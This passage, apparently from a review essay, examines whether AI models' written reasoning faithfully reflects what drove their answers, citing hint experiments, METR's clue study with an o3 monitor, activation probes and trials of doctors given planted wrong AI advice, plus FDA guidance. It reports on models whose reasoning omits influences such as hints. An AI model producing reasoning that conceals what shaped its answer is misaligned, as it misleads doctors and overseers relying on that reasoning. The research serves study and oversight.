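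Zaman and Srivastava next had the models write 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of several would mention the hint. With 16 responses and a hint attributed to a professor, the chance was close to 90% for Google's Gemma-3-4B and below 50% for the other two models. They conclude that limited space explains much of the models' failure to mention hints. But the chance of at least one mention rises with the number of responses whenever a mention is possible at all. If a model mentions the hint one time in five, the chance of at least one mention in 16 responses is 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or about 97%, but a user who reads one response will usually see none. The chance hardly rose for two other kinds of hint, which is better evidence and suggests that the models could report the professor's hint but not the others.

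Their strongest experiment separates two routes by which a hint can affect an answer:

direct effect = P(hinted answer, with the hint and the original reasoning) − P(hinted answer, with neither changed)

indirect effect = P(hinted answer, without the hint but with the reasoning written under it) − P(hinted answer, with neither changed)

Suppose a model gives heart attack a probability of 5% in the invented embolism case. If we add a hint but keep the model's original reasoning, the probability rises to 25%, a direct effect of 20 points. If we instead leave out the hint but insert the reasoning the model wrote after seeing it, the probability rises from 5% to 60%, an indirect effect of 55 points. Most of the hint's influence would then pass through the written reasoning, even if that reasoning never mentions the hint.

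With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three question sets. Linzmayer and Elhadad found the same kind of influence in their 40 medical traces. So reasoning can omit a hint and still help produce the answer. The size of the effect is harder to interpret, because reasoning written with a hint may name the hinted option, and the model could copy that option without following the argument.

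The judge used to detect mentions was also unreliable. It agreed with the researchers' own labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real mentions. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the first two tests on texts that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

This reply refutes the claim that reasoning which omits a hint must have no effect on the model's answer, but it is less reassuring to a doctor. A doctor reading a coherent argument for a heart attack needs to know if it began with a suggestion in the referral letter, and could miss that as easily with an incomplete account as with a false one.

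### When a task requires written steps

The usual hints are also very easy to use. A model can read "the answer is C" and choose C without writing anything, so its reasoning need not mention the hint. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested harder hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). Its researchers took mathematics problems that the models always failed and added clues to the answer. One clue gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The problems had no answer options, to rule out lucky guesses.

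METR first tested whether each model could work out a clue without writing any steps. It then examined 21,272 responses in which the model had used a clue that it could not work out that way. Only three had reasoning that plausibly left out both the main steps and any mention of the clue. This standard is relaxed, since a model that worked through the clue's arithmetic passed even if it attributed the numbers to a dream. When METR counted only explicit acknowledgement of the clue, the models were unreliable even on complex clues.

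METR also had OpenAI's o3 read the reasoning, without seeing the clue, and judge whether the model had used one. o3 caught 99.3% of the cases where it had, and wrongly flagged 3.8% of honest solutions. It did almost as well on easy clues, which the model often didn't acknowledge in its reasoning. Unfaithful reasoning can therefore still contain enough information for a reader to detect that the model used a clue.

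The detector could treat missing working as suspicious, because an honest solution to a very hard mathematics problem takes pages. A reader of medical reasoning would often lack this sign, since a short, plausible argument can be made for almost any option in a medical exam question. METR also used an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which they otherwise tended to ignore.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, measured whether a model relies more or less on its written steps as questions get harder. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, put an error into one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and let the model continue. The table shows how often Gemma-2-9B ended with a wrong answer after the error.

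| Questions | Accuracy without the error | Wrong answer after the error |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Exams in many subjects (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

Because the errors were of different kinds, Jia and Mu also made the same sort of numerical change in easy and hard arithmetic. The model followed the change in 3.9% of the easy problems and 64.5% of the hard ones. Human annotators found that automatic scoring had exaggerated the rate on the puzzles, which they put at 24% in a random sample instead of 44%. Their figure was still higher than the rates on MMLU (15%) and school mathematics (0%).

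Difficulty here means difficulty for that model. Within MMLU, the rate of following errors ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in "global facts", a subject that depends more on knowledge than on long reasoning. Some of the effect may therefore come from uncertainty, since a model without a firm answer is easier to mislead. A small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 followed far fewer errors, and its rate did not rise steadily with difficulty. Jia and Mu tested no model larger than 9 billion parameters.

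*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. It used probes, small programs trained on a model's internal activity, to predict the final answer while the model was still reasoning. On MMLU questions, the probes could often predict the answer near the start, long before a second model could do so from the written reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, the probes started close to chance and improved as the reasoning progressed. For DeepSeek-R1, they improved at about the same pace as the second model. Stopping once a probe was confident shortened the reasoning by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA Diamond, with similar accuracy.

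A medical exam question that a strong model can answer from memory probably resembles the MMLU questions, and the model may settle on an answer before writing much of its reasoning. A long case with conflicting findings may be closer to GPQA Diamond. Reasoning written after the model has chosen an answer can still be accurate. Even when a model closely follows its written steps, they may be incomplete, because a hint it doesn't mention can have shaped them.

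### Why the text alone cannot establish faithfulness

Two models could write the same answer to the invented case, word for word. One might weigh the surgery, the breathlessness and the low oxygen, while the other might match the question to one in its training data and write a suitable argument afterwards. Only the first text would be faithful, but any score calculated from the words alone must be the same for both. This applies to a physician's rating, a comparison with reference reasoning and a trained grader's step scores, however accurately they measure soundness.

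Reading a model's stated reasoning is sometimes enough to show that it is unfaithful. If the stated steps lead to one answer and the model gives another, something other than those steps produced the model's answer. Reasoning with no such contradiction may still be unfaithful, so passing this check is only weak evidence of faithfulness.

Any positive evidence of faithfulness has to come from changing something or looking inside the model. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a test in which researchers change the factors that the reasoning presents as decisive and check whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. If the model writes that a clear X-ray made pneumonia unlikely, it should rate pneumonia as more likely when given an X-ray with a dense white patch. A pass covers only the factors the researchers changed. Barez and colleagues likewise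 point out that a low rate of acknowledging hints is evidence of unfaithfulness, but a high rate does not show that the other steps mattered or that nothing else was left out.

A failed test likewise shows only that the reasoning left out one influence on one question. The same reasoning may correctly report that low oxygen counted towards embolism, and the same model may acknowledge a different kind of hint nine times out of ten. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) points out that most of these tests judge a whole response or a whole model and do not examine what each step contributed.

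Reasoning that often omits an influence can still help a reader who knows how often this happens. Suppose an outside suggestion decides 20 of a model's 100 answers, and the reasoning admits this in half of those cases, roughly Sonnet's rate for the professor hint. The reader can check those 10 answers first. Of the remaining 90 answers, 10 still came from the suggestion, or 11%, compared with 20% of the original 100. If the reasoning admitted the influence 90% of the time, only 2 of the remaining 82 answers would have come from the suggestion, or about 2%. The calculation needs an admission rate measured on the same model, with similar questions and the same kind of suggestion, because the rate can vary with all three.

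## What readers do with a model's reasoning

Doctors and patients rarely know how often a model's reasoning leaves out something that influenced the answer, so they have to judge the reasoning from the text alone. Written reasoning could help them by exposing a false step that the answer alone wouldn't show, or it could make a wrong answer more convincing. To find out which happens, a trial has to show the reasoning to some readers and withhold it from others. Many trials instead compare doctors with and without AI support, and others vary only whether the advice is right.

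### Physicians' judgements and lay trust

After their three tests of models, Afolabi and colleagues ran an experiment with human readers. They had the same three models answer 30 questions that people had posted on a public medical forum. Five physicians and ten lay people, with an average age of about 25, rated all 90 responses from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them. The physicians rated qualities such as medical accuracy, logical consistency and potential harm. The lay people rated how trustworthy, understandable and actionable the advice was.

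Agreement was moderate, with an ICC of 0.49 for the physicians and 0.50 for the lay people. These figures are for each panel's average rating. The formula for averaging raters, applied in reverse, gives an ICC of about 0.16 for a single physician and 0.09 for a single lay person, so one person's rating predicted another's poorly.

The correlations in the table compare the two panels' average ratings across each model's 30 responses.

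| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical accuracy, physicians' average | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Trustworthiness, lay average | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Correlation of lay trust with accuracy | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| Correlation of lay trust with logical consistency | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Correlation of lay trust with potential harm | −0.34 | −0.01 | −0.14 |

Lay readers trusted Gemini's responses more when they were more accurate, but trust had no detectable link with accuracy for the other two models. None of the correlations with potential harm was statistically significant, so there is no good evidence that lay readers could recognize dangerous advice. They tended to find ChatGPT's responses harder to understand when those responses were more accurate (correlation of −0.37) or more complete (−0.38).

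With only 30 responses per model, even the gap between 0.03 and 0.47 could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.08). Unreliable ratings also limit how high a correlation can be. Even if the two panels' underlying judgements matched perfectly, averages with reliabilities of 0.49 and 0.50 would correlate at only about √(0.49 × 0.50), or 0.49, so Gemini's 0.47 is close to the highest value one could expect.

The physicians saw only the question and the response, so they were rating soundness, although the paper's abstract describes their ratings as assessments of faithfulness. The lay ratings of trust measure plausibility. The prompt also asked for concise answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people react to long reasoning.

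### Trials that planted wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. The 44 physicians, all registered in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and conventional resources as they wished. One group got the original recommendations, while the other got a set in which the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six.

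Blinded physicians scored the participants' diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with the original recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed ones, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The share of cases with the right leading diagnosis fell from 90.5% to 76.1%. Only three of the six cases were altered, so if the errors did no harm in the other three, the average loss in the altered cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted the model, so the loss was presumably larger still for those who read its advice.

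Both groups had access to a model's advice, and only the correctness of that advice differed. The trial is good evidence that wrong advice does harm even when doctors have been trained to question it, but it can't show whether the accompanying reasons increased or reduced that harm.

An earlier experiment suggests that wrong advice can make readers much less accurate even without persuasive prose. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on the standard breast imaging scale. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For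 very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

### A trial that varied the explanation

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) varied what doctors saw by randomly assigning 101 American radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* image quiz, typing the diagnosis instead of choosing from options. The control group had no AI support. The others saw output from GPT-4, now an old model, in one of three formats, with any errors left in. The last column of the table shows how often the radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model when the model was wrong. A range means the figure depended on whether the model's explanation was also wrong.

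| What the radiologists saw | Accuracy compared with control | Model's own accuracy | Gave the model's wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | +5.0 points | 75% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short justifications | +2.5 points | 65% (first choice) | 63–80% |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 80% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning did 7.2 points better than those who saw little or no explanation (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

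The last column does not support that conclusion, because when the model was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning gave its diagnosis about as often as those who saw almost none. The benefit more likely came from cases the model got right. With step-by-step reasoning, the model got 16 of 20 cases right instead of 15, and that extra case could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points if every radiologist followed the model. The reasoning may also have persuaded more radiologists to accept correct diagnoses, which would be useful but is different from helping them catch errors.

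Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the format from that of the advice's quality. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a regression that controlled for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. But the advantage was no longer significant when they kept only the cases in which correctness was the same in every format. Accuracy on these cases was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the ranked list and 89.6% with little or no explanation. The published percentages are consistent with a set of only eight cases, and with scores this high the model was probably right in nearly all of them, so these cases are a weak test of whether doctors catch errors.

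The most worrying result was that radiologists who saw a ranked list of possible diagnoses usually gave the model's first choice, even when it was wrong. Doctors use such lists to avoid settling on a diagnosis too early. The format may not be the whole cause, because the model made different mistakes in each format and some radiologists would have made the same mistakes without the model.

*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two studies with less encouraging results about explanations. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses they were shown, although the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

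### Citations and warning signals

A model can show its sources instead of its reasoning. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that answers dermatology questions and displays passages from guidelines and a textbook, but no written reasoning. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they first answered alone, then saw the system's chosen option and cited passages, judged whether each passage supported that option, and gave a final answer.

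The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 correct ones. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the system was wrong. Of these, physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the passages supported the system's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

This does not prove that the citations misled the physicians. They judged the passages after seeing the system's answer, and those already inclined to accept it may have been more willing to see support for it. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers are small and that they did not experimentally vary the quality of the citations. It is still plausible, as they suggest, that physicians did not reliably notice when a passage covered the right disease and drug but did not establish the claim.

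An independent warning may help more. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested one with 72 AI-trained physicians and six cases, three of which had errors planted in ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings from three other models. This group's diagnostic reasoning scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial doesn't show which of the two signals helped, and neither signal included a reason for the recommendation.

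All of these experiments used prepared cases, and doctors may behave differently with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in real clinics. A classifier could not distinguish notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who did not, which the researchers consider compelling evidence against direct copying. But the analysis looked for systematic differences across many notes, so it could have missed doctors adopting a wrong suggestion for a few patients.

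### What US rules ask developers to show

In the United States, a doctor's ability to check a recommendation also affects how the government regulates the software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device, and therefore from device regulation, if it meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support a health professional's decisions. It must also be intended to let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendations.

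The Food and Drug Administration explains how it interprets these criteria in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). This final guidance is not binding, and developers may meet the fourth criterion in other ways. To meet it, the FDA recommends that developers provide:

- the intended use, users and patients
- the medical information the software needs as input
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the software, including the data and the results of clinical studies
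- relevant facts about the individual patient, including what is missing or unknown

One of the agency's examples of acceptable software lists treatment options for kidney failure. It identifies the guidelines it uses, describes how the patient's details match their criteria and flags missing information. An unacceptable example recommends follow-up after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases. It does not adequately disclose its inputs or details of the training data, and the doctor cannot find out "the key variables that influenced the recommendations."

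The guidance does not call for a model's written reasoning. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists AI among the subjects the guidance does not address, although the guidance mentions AI techniques as one approach that developers might describe. The guidance therefore leaves open whether reasoning of unknown faithfulness could help to meet the fourth criterion. The answer depends on what "basis" means, because a model's text can contain two kinds of statement. The table uses the invented embolism case.

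| Statement in the model's text | How a doctor could check it |
|---|---|
| "The chest X-ray is clear." | Read the X-ray report |
| "An ECG without ST elevation rules out a heart attack." | Consult a guideline, which would show that it is false |
| "I chose embolism because of the recent surgery." | No document can confirm it; someone would have to remove the surgery from the case and ask the model again |

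The first two statements are about the patient and about medicine, so a doctor can check them against the record and the guidelines even if they didn't influence the model's answer. If "basis" means grounds that would justify the recommendation, the model's reasoning could supply part of it even when its faithfulness is unknown, as long as it identifies its sources. The developer would still have to provide the information about validation separately.

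The third statement is about how the model reached its answer. The failed mammogram example suggests that the FDA also expects some of this information, because the example refers to variables that influenced the recommendation. Unfaithful reasoning could give the wrong variables even if every fact in it matches the record, for example by leaving out a suggestion in a referral letter that decided the answer. If the FDA does expect this information, a developer would need evidence from experiments on the model as well as from its text.

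Software used for the invented patient would probably fail the fourth criterion. The FDA considers that software for urgent decisions does not meet it, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the recommendation. One of the agency's examples is software that identifies possible heart attacks from reported ST changes and blood tests. Covington notes that the FDA has not made clear when a decision counts as time-critical. Software that advises patients directly is also outside the exclusion, however good its explanations are.

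The agency warns that automation bias increases under time pressure, but wrong advice also lowered the scores of the physicians in Pakistan, who had conventional resources and an average of more than 12 minutes per case. Doctors who are able to check a recommendation won't necessarily do so. According to the guidance, some developers may need usability testing to determine whether their software meets the fourth criterion. In such a test, developers could give all the doctors the same recommendations, including some with planted errors, and show the reasoning to only half of them.
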